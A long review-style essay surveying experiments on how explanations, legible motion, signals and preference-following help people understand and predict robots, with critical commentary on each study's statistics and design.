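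Ninety-two people took the test on the robot's tablet. Each saw a photograph of the moment the robot made its last decision. Thirty read only what the robot had tried to do, 31 also read a reason (such as that the person was looking at the robot), and 31 read the reason followed by a counterfactual statement. All the participants then had to imagine that someone called Bob was also in the scene. The question changed one fact about Bob, such as where he was looking, and offered three possible decisions by the robot and "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" 0.

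The average score was 0.06 with no reason, 0.23 with a reason, and 0.03 with a reason and a counterfactual statement. Someone who picked one of the three decisions at random would score −0.33 on average, so even the people who read no reason had some idea of what the robot would do.

Love and colleagues conclude that reasons helped and that the counterfactual statements cancelled the benefit. Their regression finds both effects significant, but the averages are much less convincing. The difference of 0.17 between the first two groups has a standard error of about 0.23, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.3 to 0.6. If two or three of the 31 people who answered correctly had answered wrongly, the difference would have disappeared. The difference of 0.20 between the short and long explanations is about as uncertain. The regression puts the benefit of a reason at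 0.43, more than twice the raw difference, and the paper's description of the analysis doesn't explain why. They call the model a logistic regression but report statistics that belong to a linear one.

The question also concerned the same factor as the explanation. When asked what would happen if Bob looked away, people who had read that the robot greeted someone because of their gaze already knew that gaze mattered, while the group given no reasons had to work this out. The test therefore measures whether people can apply a reason to a new person, which is harder than repeating it but easier than predicting the robot's choice when several things change at once. Because the rules were hand-written, the researchers could draw a complete diagram of what affected the decision.

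The longer explanations did worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Love and colleagues suggest that these explanations may have contained too much information or given a false impression of the robot's intentions. In the example above, a person who reads that the robot would have waved at B if B had been more engaged could think that it wanted to talk to B and settled for A. A third plausible reason is that the counterfactual statement, which describes the original scene without Bob, drew people towards B when the right answer was Bob.

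People may like counterfactual statements even if these don't help them predict what a robot will do. In Cruz, Young and colleagues' *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), people with little knowledge of machine learning gave slightly higher ratings to explanations that compared the robot's action with an alternative. They also far preferred explanations that gave an action's chance of success to ones that gave its Q-value (7.56 against 1.94 out of 10). The study collected only ratings and did not test prediction.

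### Deciding whether to believe a robot scout

A person who works with a robot also has to know when to rely on it. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, studied this with a simulated robot that scouted buildings for gunmen and dangerous chemicals. The robot declared each building safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear added time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the start. Each of the 140 participants had three missions of eight buildings.

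The robot planned its actions using an explicit model of the mission. One version was always right. Another had a faulty camera and sometimes declared a building safe when there were gunmen inside. Some participants received only the robot's verdict. Others also saw how confident it was, as a percentage, or what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected. These are the averages for the robot with the faulty camera:

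| | Verdict only | With confidence level | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |

Both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure in the table except how often people followed the robot. This robot was right about four times out of five, so someone who always obeyed it would have been right about 80 per cent of the time. People who received explanations did better than that, so they must have ignored the robot some of the times it was wrong. For example, its confidence dropped when its sensors disagreed, and people could learn to be careful below a certain percentage. People who received only the verdict did worse than if they had always obeyed, perhaps because a few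 bad experiences led them to ignore good advice as well. Explanations made no significant difference with the robot that was always right, which made no mistakes for people to catch.

This is good evidence that explanations help people use a robot's advice, but only indirect evidence about prediction. Participants already knew the robot's verdict when they had to judge whether the building was dangerous, so they never had to predict what the robot would do. A prediction test would have described a building and asked for the verdict in advance. People who had seen the sensor readings might have done well, having noticed that the camera never reported gunmen and that the robot tended to call buildings with gunmen in them safe. Those who had seen only percentages would have had much less to go on because, as Wang and colleagues point out, people can't tell from a confidence level that the camera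 is at fault. Wang and colleagues find it worrying that participants who saw only percentages still felt they understood how the robot made decisions, and they acknowledge that they never tested this understanding.

Pynadath, Gurney and Wang's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (2022) describes a later version in which the robot used reinforcement learning during a single mission of 45 buildings. As in the rescue-building experiment, the robot drew its reasons for each verdict from the path through a decision tree, here giving them as sensor readings. To explain what it had learned, it compared the tree before and after the latest update. One group received both kinds of explanation, another received only the reasons for each verdict, and a third received neither.

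Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) summarise the results in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*. People who were told both the reasons for each of the robot's verdicts and how its policy had changed made significantly more correct decisions than either of the other groups. They also followed the robot more often, mainly when it advised them to leave the gear off. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang report no such advantage for people who were told only the reasons. This suggests that when a policy keeps changing, people need to hear about the changes as well as the reasons for each verdict.

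Some of the learning explanations predicted the robot's future behaviour. After one mistake, the robot reported that it had updated its model but would still give the same recommendation if its sensors picked up the same readings. Participants could have used this to predict a later recommendation, but the reported results cover only how often people followed the robot and how often they decided correctly. The researchers had also scripted the sensor readings so that everyone received the same sequence of right and wrong recommendations. This made the comparison between groups fairer, but it also prevented the robot from developing unexpected behaviour.

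How often someone follows a robot is an especially poor measure of how well they can predict it. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang found in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) that people who followed the robot's first recommendation in a 45-building mission later followed it about 12 percentage points more often than those who didn't. They made that first choice before seeing the robot be right or wrong, so part of the difference must come from something other than what they learned about it. Ratings have a similar problem. In the experiment with the planning robot, people whose own decisions had turned out well rated the robot as more benevolent than others did, even after the researchers controlled for the version of the robot and how often people had followed it.

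Explanations may also matter less as people gain experience. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) found that an explanation affected people's trust at first, but that after several trials they trusted the robot equally whether or not they had received one.

### Watching a robot open medicine bottles

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reports the best test of prediction with a physical robot. The two-armed robot learned to open medicine bottles from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. Some bottles had safety caps that open only when pushed or pinched in the right way. A camera can't measure these forces, so they are hard to learn by watching.

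From the demonstrations, the robot learned a grammar, which is a set of probabilistic rules for the order of actions, such as grasp, push, twist, let go. It also learned to predict the next action from the forces on its gripper, using a neural network. A program combined the grammar and the network to choose each action. The robot had therefore learned its policy, although engineers had designed the individual actions.

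The experimenters assigned 150 people to five groups of 30. Everyone watched one video of the robot opening a bottle and another of it failing to open the same bottle. One group saw only the videos. Each of the other groups also saw either a live view of the plan from the grammar, a live display of the forces on the gripper, both, or a short text at the end summarising why the robot had succeeded or failed. People then rated how much they trusted the robot to open a bottle, from 0 to 100.

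In the prediction test, participants watched a new video of the robot with the same bottle. After each action, they chose the next one from eight options. No group saw any explanations during this test, so people had to rely on what they had learned. (In the rescue-building experiment, by contrast, people could read the explanation while they predicted.) Edmonds and colleagues give the averages in a supplement:

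| Explanation during the first two videos | Trust (0 to 100) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Plan | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Plan and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

The live view of the plan, with or without the forces, significantly raised both trust and prediction accuracy. Showing the forces alone did not significantly raise either. The text summary improved prediction accuracy without raising trust, another sign that the two do not always rise together.

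The evidence that the plan view helps is fairly strong (p = 0.004 alone and p = 0.002 with the forces). The evidence for the text summary is weaker (p = 0.036) and would not be significant after correcting for the ten possible comparisons between the groups. But the text summary was not significantly worse than the plan view for prediction. Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, and conclude that text summaries are not an effective way to gain trust. For someone who has to work near the robot, the improvement in prediction may be the more useful result.

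It's less clear what people learned from the plan view. It named each action as the robot performed it, and someone who sees only the video may not notice that the gripper is pushing down on the cap. The names alone might have been enough for people to predict the next action, because the robot often repeats the same cycle of grasping, pushing, twisting, letting go and moving back. Anyone who has recognised this cycle can predict most of the next actions without knowing why the robot pushes. Another group that saw the names of the actions but not the plan would have shown whether the plan added anything.

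The test also did not show whether people could predict what the robot would do with a different bottle. The robot had learned to pinch one kind of cap instead of pushing it, but participants made predictions only about the bottle they had already seen.

On the bottle that the robot had to pinch, the neural network that used the forces did better on its own than the grammar did, so the forces were important to the robot's success. Yet displaying them did little to help the people watching. Designers therefore can't assume that showing the information a robot relies on will help viewers.

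Despite these limitations, this experiment is one of the few that used a physical robot with learned behaviour, included a group that saw no explanations, and tested people after the explanations had stopped. Its main weakness as evidence about encounters with real robots is that people watched recordings.

### Telling a teacher what the robot is unsure of

A robot that learns from people can also use explanations to get better teaching. Gu and colleagues found that people predicted a learning robot better after watching it try what they had taught it. In Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm instead tells its teacher which part of the task it is unsure about.

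The arm has to carry a mug of coffee across a table while keeping it upright, low, and away from people and a laptop. Suppose the teacher's demonstrations pass the laptop at many different distances. The teacher may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on the coffee. The robot's model of the teacher shows why it can't tell which. It takes the probability that a teacher demonstrates a path τ to be

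P(τ) ∝ exp( β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … )

Each φ measures one feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop. The weight θ is how much the teacher cares about that feature, and β is how closely they attend to it. Only the product βθ affects the demonstrations, so a product near zero could mean that either β or θ is near zero.

The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations to find those the teacher may have neglected. It compares this variation with what simulated teachers produce when they attend to the feature and when they don't. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then names the uncertain feature and asks for more demonstrations.

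Twelve people taught a real robot arm under three conditions, guiding it by hand each time. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first performed the task as it had learned it so far, so that people could see what was wrong. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers chose this feature themselves so that the robot always named the right one. This part of the study therefore tests the value of a correct explanation, not the robot's ability to find one.

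The researchers then measured how well the robot's learned rewards matched the intended ones, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best paths. The match improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.016 when people watched the robot first and by 0.018 when they had no guidance. The difference between naming the feature and either alternative was highly statistically significant, but each change was only about 2 per cent of the scale.

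The improvement depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, it assumed that people had concentrated on that feature and gave more weight to what the new demonstrations showed about it. Without this weighting, the match got worse by 0.017, much as in the other two conditions. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature therefore seems to have helped mainly by giving the robot good reason to assume that people were attending to it, and the demonstrations themselves may not have been much better.

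The features people emphasised are more relevant to how well they understood the robot. When the robot named a feature, people overwhelmingly reported emphasising it, but after watching the robot, they often misidentified the problem. This doesn't contradict Gu and colleagues' results. Their participants watched five runs on a simple grid and had to predict moves, whereas a single run of an arm with four objectives may leave a viewer unsure which objective it has misunderstood. Merker and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the arm's path, so their experiment can't show which method would help people more with prediction.

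Five participants preferred the explanations, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. Ratings of mental and physical effort did not differ significantly. Some people liked being told exactly what to work on, while others found it easier to correct a path they had seen.

The explanations were also ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people showed it how to keep a safe working distance and brought the arm closer than they had in the other conditions. Others moved the arm as far away as they could. The distance varied more than twice as much between people as it did when the robot gave no guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest combining the name of the feature with a picture of the intended behaviour.

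## Experiments that change the robot's behaviour instead

An explanation helps only people who notice it and interpret it as intended. A robot can instead move in a way that people can understand without an explanation. This movement is somewhat less efficient, as an explicable plan is, but its purpose is often to reveal the robot's goal rather than to match what people expect.

### The mathematics of readable motion

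Dragan and colleagues put their observer, who expects efficiency, into formulas. Let C[ξ] be the cost of a path ξ as the observer judges it, which in the simplest case is its length. If the observer knows the goal, a path's predictability falls as its cost rises:

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to compare the candidates. For each goal G, they consider how much of a detour the movement so far would be on the way there. Let S be the starting point, Q the robot's current position and V_G(Q) the lowest cost of getting from Q to G. The probability they give to G is then

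P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

P(G) is the probability they gave G before the robot moved. The numerator depends on the total cost of reaching G by this path, and the denominator depends on the cost of the best path, so a goal becomes less probable as the path towards it gets less efficient.

Suppose a robot's hand is 10 units from each of two objects, A and B, and the observer thinks both equally likely. The hand is going to A. It can move straight there or swing out on the side away from B. This is the position about halfway, with length as the cost:

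| | Direct path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | 5 | 5.5 |
| Distance left to A | 5 | 5.3 |
| Distance left to B | 7 | 8.5 |
| Excess over the shortest path to A | 0 | 0.8 |
| Excess over the shortest path to B | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of A | 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88 | e⁻⁰·⁸ / (e⁻⁰·⁸ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.96 |

The curved path is a less efficient way to reach either goal, but the loss is much greater for B, so the observer becomes more confident that the hand is going to A. The path also adds 0.8 units of travel, which makes the movement less predictable. To someone who already knows that the hand is going to A, the curved path is only e⁻⁰·⁸ ≈ 0.45 times as likely as the direct one.

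The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal G\* over the whole movement, which lasts for a time T:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G\* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

The weight f(t) favours early recognition. With this choice, the first half of the movement counts for three quarters of the score.

To generate legible motion, a program starts with the most predictable path and adjusts it step by step to raise its legibility score. The resulting path swings out in an exaggerated way, although nobody programmed the exaggeration. The swing gets larger if the objects are closer together or the whole scene is smaller. If every distance in the example were halved, the observer would give A a probability of only 0.73 halfway along the direct path. For the middle of three objects, the direct path is already the most legible, because swinging to either side would suggest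 that the robot was reaching for the object on that side.

With two goals, the legibility score can keep rising however wide the robot's path swings, but real observers would eventually suspect a fault. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore set a maximum cost, C[ξ] ≤ β. They call the paths within this limit a trust region because they trust their model of the observer only there.

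### Tests of reaching movements

In the original experiment, 432 people recruited online watched slowed-down videos of a reach for one of two objects close together. Some saw a dot move across the screen, others a two-armed robot called HERB, and others a person whose head was out of the picture. Each kind of video had a predictable version and a legible one.

To measure predictability, the researchers told people the goal and had them draw the path they expected. People then watched the video and rated how well it matched, from 1 to 7. They gave the predictable version an average of 0.8 points more, but the type of path accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. The difference held for the dot and the person. (The paper prints p = 0.28 for the person but treats the result as significant, so this is probably a misprint for 0.028.)

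It did not hold for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would have to avoid the other object. The other four expected HERB to be more careful than a human, to move one joint at a time, to grasp the bottle from above, or to push against the other object for support. No single cost function fits all of these expectations. This is a serious problem for the theory because it uses the same cost to calculate legible motion.

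Other participants, who did not know the robot's goal, stopped the video as soon as they thought they had worked it out. Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers scored more the earlier they came. The average score was 6.75 for the legible version and 5.73 for the predictable one, compared with 2.5 for random guesses at random times. This is direct evidence that people can read the exaggerated motion sooner (p = 0.019), but again the effect was small.

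The effect was larger when the researchers used only the dot and varied the size of the swing. Among 297 people, legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off. It did not fall even at 320, apparently because most people who saw the widest swing answered almost at once and so never had to interpret the middle of the path. In a follow-up with 90 people, the video always stopped halfway. These people were more confident in correct answers at β = 40 than at 320, and at 320 they were more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

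These experiments used videos. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that a person and a robot did together, and reported better performance and more trust and comfort.

### Viewing angle and clutter

A robot's movement may not be legible to everyone in the room. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten formulas for scoring legibility with people's guesses about a robot arm's target. They filmed the arm making eight hand-designed reaches towards three objects and stopped each film at four points. About 80 of the 640 participants guessed the target of each reach. For most formulas, the correlation between the scores and the share of correct guesses was around 0.5 in magnitude. This may overstate how well some formulas measure legibility, because guesses generally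 improved as people saw more of the reach, so a formula could do well just by tracking how far the arm had moved.

In a second test, 102 people saw two simulated reaches from one of three angles. The angle affected how many guessed correctly, but only two of the ten formulas account for it. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula does not, and it scored a straight reach higher than one that people found easier to read. Two reaches are too few to reject the formula, but designers can't rely on a computed score instead of testing with people. Even the formula that agreed best with people's guesses in the first test uses human guesses to calculate its score.

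Most of this research uses two or three objects with clear space between them. For *Through the Clutter* (2024), Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues had 40 people stand in front of real Baxter robots, with either five objects in a row or 20 crowded together. The robot paused during each reach so that people could name its most likely targets. The team compared two legible planners. One, by Bodden and colleagues, had done best overall among the practical formulas in the 2022 comparison. The other, which was new, treats the target as a magnet that attracts the hand and every other object as a magnet that repels it.

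People's guesses were much worse with 20 objects than with five under both planners (p < 0.0001), as expected with more objects to choose from. The planners did equally well with five objects. With 20, people's guesses were significantly closer to the target under the new planner, but people were still unsure after the first part of the reach. The experiment didn't include an ordinary direct reach for comparison, so it doesn't show that legible planning helps in clutter. Many participants asked for smoother movements and some for straight lines, and participants found the sharp turns and sudden stops confusing.

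### Foreseeing a robot's mistakes

Someone who supervises a robot needs to recognise its goal in time to correct it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this with 60 people and a real robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person supervised 64 placements and could push the arm to a different place at any time. The arm moved predictably, legibly or illegibly. When it moved illegibly, it first headed for holes it was not going to use. Without corrections, one version of the robot would have succeeded in 75 per cent of placements and another in 25 per cent. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it was following preset paths.

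The robot's competence significantly affected how accurately people told successes from failures, but its legibility did not. People failed to correct 11.3 per cent of the incompetent robot's mistakes, compared with 2.8 per cent of the competent robot's. They also interfered with 9.8 per cent of the competent robot's successes, compared with 2.0 per cent of the incompetent robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

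With only ten people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect of legibility. The task also gave legible motion little chance to help. Half of the failures ended on the bench near the correct hole, and a wide swing that shows the robot is heading for the red hole rather than the blue one doesn't show whether it will miss slightly. People also corrected the incompetent robot late, when it had on average completed more than 95 per cent of its path in both the legible and the predictable conditions, so early information about its goal was of little use to them.

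The result complicates Pagliarani and colleagues' proposal for solving the problem with HERB. They suggest replacing the assumed cost function with a model of what people expect, fitted to movements that people demonstrate and refined by recording when they intervene. Movements where people don't intervene would count as more predictable. But if people intervene less with a robot they think is bad, the model would partly measure their opinion of the robot. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend testing the model's estimates against questionnaires and against how accurately people anticipate what the robot will do.

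### Body language, lights and words

A robot can signal what it will do with more than its path. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals on Spot, a four-legged robot. The researchers scripted the signals, which included leaning into a turn, bowing to give way, indicator lights, and a short written or spoken phrase such as "turning left". In each scenario, the robot took the same path whatever the signal. The researchers speak of legible motion, but their test is closer to predictability. In it, 210 people each watched ten short videos and picked the robot's next action, such as turning left or letting a pedestrian go first.

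| Signal | Correct predictions (approximate) |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body language | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

People predicted significantly more accurately with every signal than with no signal, when they did no better than picking at random from the six options. The high scores for words are unsurprising, since people only had to repeat what the robot had announced. Such an announcement gives no reason, so it isn't an explanation, but it may be all a passer-by needs. Adding a second signal to words did not make predictions more accurate.

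People were nearly always wrong about the videos in which the robot used no body language. Adding body language tripled their accuracy, to almost 50%, but slightly lowered their confidence, from about 4.7 to 4.2 out of 7.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that online videos may favour words over body movements. In a street, people may not hear the robot, see its display or speak its language, but they can see its body from most directions. Cohen and colleagues also had not optimised the movements for legibility, so more legible movements might narrow the gap.

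### Training a policy to be readable

Engineers planned or scripted the movements in all of these experiments. A robot that learns by trial and error could learn legible movement too, if its reward includes a term for it. Bied and Chetouani (2020), in *Integrating an Observer in Interactive Reinforcement Learning to Learn Legible Trajectories*, add feedback from an observer to the training. In the notation of Wallkotter and colleagues, the reward for a path is roughly

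β · legibility − ε · length

where β and ε are now weights that the designer chooses. Bied and Chetouani tried three measures of legibility: Dragan and Srinivasa's score, the same score without the extra weight on early recognition, and one based only on the distances d to the goals, which at each moment equals

exp(−σ d\*) / [exp(−σ d₁) + exp(−σ d₂) + …]

Here d\* is the distance to the true goal and σ sets how sharply the observer distinguishes near from far. For A and B, with σ = 1, this gives the same 0.88 and 0.96 as before, because both objects are equally far from the start.

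If the training counted only the observer's probability at the halfway point, the curved path to A would score 0.08 better on legibility and 0.8 worse on length. The robot would learn to swing out only if the legibility weight β were more than about ten times the length weight ε.

When Wallkotter and colleagues tested these rewards on their films, the scores correlated negatively with people's guesses. The penalty meant to keep movements short outweighed the term meant to make them legible, and people guess better after seeing more of the reach. A robot trained on the rewards might still move legibly, since it would choose between complete paths. According to Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues, Bied and Chetouani evaluated their method only in an abstract graphical world, without a user study.

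A robot that learns from real people doesn't need a model of the observer. Busch and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, had a humanoid robot learn a joint task with 30 people. The reward depended on how soon the person guessed the robot's goal, whether the guess was right, and how quick and smooth the movement was. Legible behaviour emerged because it made the pair more efficient. This is some of the best evidence that a robot can learn to be legible, but every trial needs a person to watch and guess, which would be impractical for a policy that takes thousands of trials to learn.

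A third approach adjusts the policy without changing how it is trained. In *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, Persiani adjusts an already optimal policy to avoid behaviour that would make an observer infer the wrong policy.

### Policies built from a few recognisable behaviours

Designers can also restrict what a robot does to combinations of a few familiar behaviours. This should help if people predict behaviour in broad categories, which is the idea behind *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (2024). The method reduces a robot car's behaviour on a motorway to two main patterns, merging left and merging right. The researchers checked such patterns against the predictions of 22 people.

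In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) put a similar restriction on the policy itself. A person picks prototypes, which are typical examples of behaviour such as a car turning right or going straight. A "wrapper" around a trained neural network then forces every decision to be a combination of these prototypes. The wrapped policies performed no worse than the unrestricted ones. In a user study, people did better at their task with the wrapped policy and judged more accurately when to trust it.

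As Habibian and colleagues describe the study, people watched a short video of the robot performing each prototype and could then guess more accurately what it would do in its current situation. Such tests of how well people predict a learned policy are rare. But the videos are a kind of explanation, much like the demonstrations in the driving and grid-world lessons, so the restriction may not account for all of the improvement. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show one group equally well-chosen videos of an unrestricted policy.

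*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that hand-picked prototypes are expensive, hard to scale up and inconsistent from one environment to another. Its method selects them automatically from recordings of the agent, again without loss of performance. However, an example that represents the data well may not look typical to a bystander.

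The restriction could do more harm in unfamiliar situations than these results suggest. A car that can only combine turning and going straight may have no good response when it needs to reverse. Adding a prototype for every rare case would restore its flexibility, but people would have more behaviours to learn. Combinations may also be hard to interpret, because a car that is partly turning and partly going straight could look hesitant.

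### What movement cannot convey

Legible movement takes extra effort every time the robot acts. The swing towards A makes the reach 8 per cent longer, and that effort is wasted if nobody is watching or the observer already knows the goal. To make the goal clear, the legible path in one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations also passed much closer to an obstacle than people would expect.

People can also learn only a limited amount from the robot's movement. The delivery robot could turn away early to show that it is going round the mud. But no way of driving that route would show an onlooker that the robot is avoiding the mud rather than the bumps beneath it, or that it would have driven straight through if the detour had been two moves longer. A sentence of explanation can convey both facts. None of the motion experiments tested whether people who had watched legible movements could later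 predict the robot's behaviour in a new situation.

Movement is least informative when the robot is waiting for something. A robot that has stopped for a door to open looks the same as one that has broken down. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that hesitation can mean caution, giving way, a change of plan or a failure. They want people to be able to understand a robot mainly through its movement, with lights or words as a supplement. When people can't tell from its movement what the robot is about to do, they recommend that the robot openly give way or ask the person what they want.

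## An experiment that compares explanation with following people's preferences

If a robot asks people which way it should go and follows their answer, they may need no explanation of its route. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared following people's preferences with explaining the robot's decisions in a 2023 experiment at the University of Naples. Each of the 26 participants placed obstacles and a goal on a grid, and a robot used Q-learning to find a route to the goal. Each participant also chose one of four preferences for the robot's route: going round obstacles clockwise, going round them anti-clockwise, keeping to the north of the map, or keeping to the south.

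Everyone saw four versions of the robot, in random order:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the preference | Plain learning | Explanations only |
| Follows the preference | Preferences only | Both |

The robot learned its policy, and the design varies the two remedies independently, so in principle it can show what each one adds.

### How the preference shield works

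The robot follows preferences through a preference shield, which filters the actions the learning program chooses. The shield first replaces any unsafe action with a random safe one. It then substitutes the person's preferred action if that action is also safe and has a Q-value (the robot's estimate of future reward) at least as high as the Q-value of the action it would replace.

In this example with invented numbers, an obstacle is immediately to the robot's right and the goal is beyond it. The person has asked the robot to keep to the north, so the preferred action is up. The Q-values are −6 for up, −6 for down, −8 for left and −5 for right. The value for right is too high because the robot has not yet learned that the obstacle blocks the way. The procedure that Angelopoulos and colleagues published has these steps:

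1. The shield receives the program's choice, which is right because it has the highest Q-value.
2. It lists the safe actions, which are up, down and left.
3. It checks whether the choice is on the list. Right is not, so the shield picks a safe action at random, say left. It would have kept a safe choice.
4. It checks the preferred action. Up is safe, and its Q-value of −6 is higher than the −8 for left, so up replaces left.
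5. It compares the result with the program's original choice. Up differs from right, so the robot explains the change by contrasting the two actions. It might say that it went up because it would have hit the obstacle if it had gone right.
6. The robot moves up and updates its estimates, and the procedure starts again from the new square.

If the program had chosen down instead, the shield would still have switched to up, because the two Q-values are equal. If the Q-value for up had been −7, the robot would have gone down. So if the program always chose the safe action with the highest Q-value, the shield would change its choice only when there was a tie. During training, however, a robot also tries actions with lower Q-values to learn about them, and the shield can often replace these with the preferred action. An explicable plan may be worse than the robot's best plan, but the shield switches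 to an action that the robot estimates to be worse only when the original action is unsafe, as when it rejected right (−5) and the robot went up (−6) instead.

Those estimates are unreliable early in training. If they all start at zero, every action ties, so the robot takes the preferred action whenever it is safe, until that action's estimate drops. This is probably why the robot accumulated reward more slowly with the south and anti-clockwise preferences than in plain learning. The north and clockwise preferences sped it up, because they led the robot towards the goal and helped it avoid some early mistakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues argue that learning speed isn't the only thing that matters when a robot works with people. They also warn that a shield can restrict a robot's exploration so much that it never finds the best policy, although theirs always leaves the robot a feasible action.

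According to the paper's text, the robot also explains itself when it can't take the preferred action. In the published steps, however, it explains only when the shield has changed the program's choice. When the Q-value for up is −7, the robot goes down without explaining why, which may well surprise someone who asked it to keep north. The paper also doesn't specify what triggered the explanations in the version that ignored preferences, so the two explaining robots may have differed in what they said and how often, as well as in whether they followed the preference.

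### What the participants reported

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood why the robot moved as it did, how well they understood what it would do next, and how closely its behaviour matched their expectations. Angelopoulos and colleagues call these measures legibility, predictability and expectability, though Dragan uses "legibility" with a different meaning. The table gives the p-value for every significant difference they report, with the higher-rated version named first.

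| Comparison | Legibility | Predictability | Expectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations only and plain learning | none | none | none |
| Preferences only and plain learning | none | none | none |
| Preferences only and explanations only | .017 | none | none |
| Both and plain learning | .004 | .009 | .003 |
| Both and explanations only | .001 | .002 | .002 |
| Both and preferences only | none | none | .037 |

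The researchers predicted that explanations alone would make the robot more transparent than plain learning, but the results did not confirm this. They also predicted that following people's preferences would make it more transparent than either version that ignored preferences. They consider this partly supported, because people rated the preferences-only robot as more legible than the explanations-only robot. Their third prediction, that combining explanations with following preferences would do best, has the most support.

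With six comparisons for each rating, some differences may look significant by luck. If the comparisons were independent and nothing had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be 26 per cent. A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing .05 by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about .008. Five of the eight differences remain significant, all in favour of the combination. The legibility advantage of preferences alone over explanations alone (p = .017) is no longer significant, and neither is the predictability advantage of the combination over plain learning (p = .009).

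The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. Holm's correction gives the same protection but compares the smallest p-value with .05/6, the next smallest with .05/5, and so on. The p-value of .009 is then significant, because it is below its threshold of .01, but the p-value of .017 is still above its threshold of .0125. The evidence that the combination improves rated predictability over plain learning is therefore borderline, and there is only weak evidence that following preferences improves legibility more than explaining does.

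The 2025 journal version, *What is behind the curtain?* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2025), reports the same design with 26 participants, the same main findings, and the same conclusion that following preferences improves legibility compared with explanations alone. It therefore does not independently confirm the 2023 results.

The lack of significant differences is also hard to interpret. Angelopoulos and colleagues chose their sample size to have an 85 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. By the usual formula, that would take about 145 participants when the same people see both versions being compared. With 26 participants, the experiment had that chance only for effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Explanations alone could therefore have had a moderate effect in either direction without producing a significant result.

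The table does not show whether the two remedies reinforce each other. Following preferences made a significant difference when the robot explained itself and no significant difference when it didn't, but this does not establish that the two effects differ. The researchers would have had to compare the sizes of the effects, and they report only comparisons between pairs of versions.

### Ratings that rise together

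Each of the three measures is a single question, and participants didn't have to predict anything. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, the same lead author and colleagues (Angelopoulos, Lacroix et al., 2024) later argued that single questions give inconsistent and unreliable data on something as complex as transparency, and they developed a 26-item questionnaire to replace them. In one of their experiments, 322 people each saw one of eight picture stories about a robot on its way to a charging station. The stories varied separately in how well the robot explained itself, how legible it was and how predictable it was. All three affected ratings of predictability, but the explanations had a larger effect than the robot's predictability did. Partial η², a measure of how much of the variation in ratings each one accounts for, was .12 for explanations and .07 for predictability.

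The explanations may have given people information about what the robot would do next. But the researchers also suggest that people who understand something may feel that it is predictable too. The longer questionnaire can't rule this out because it still relies on self-report.

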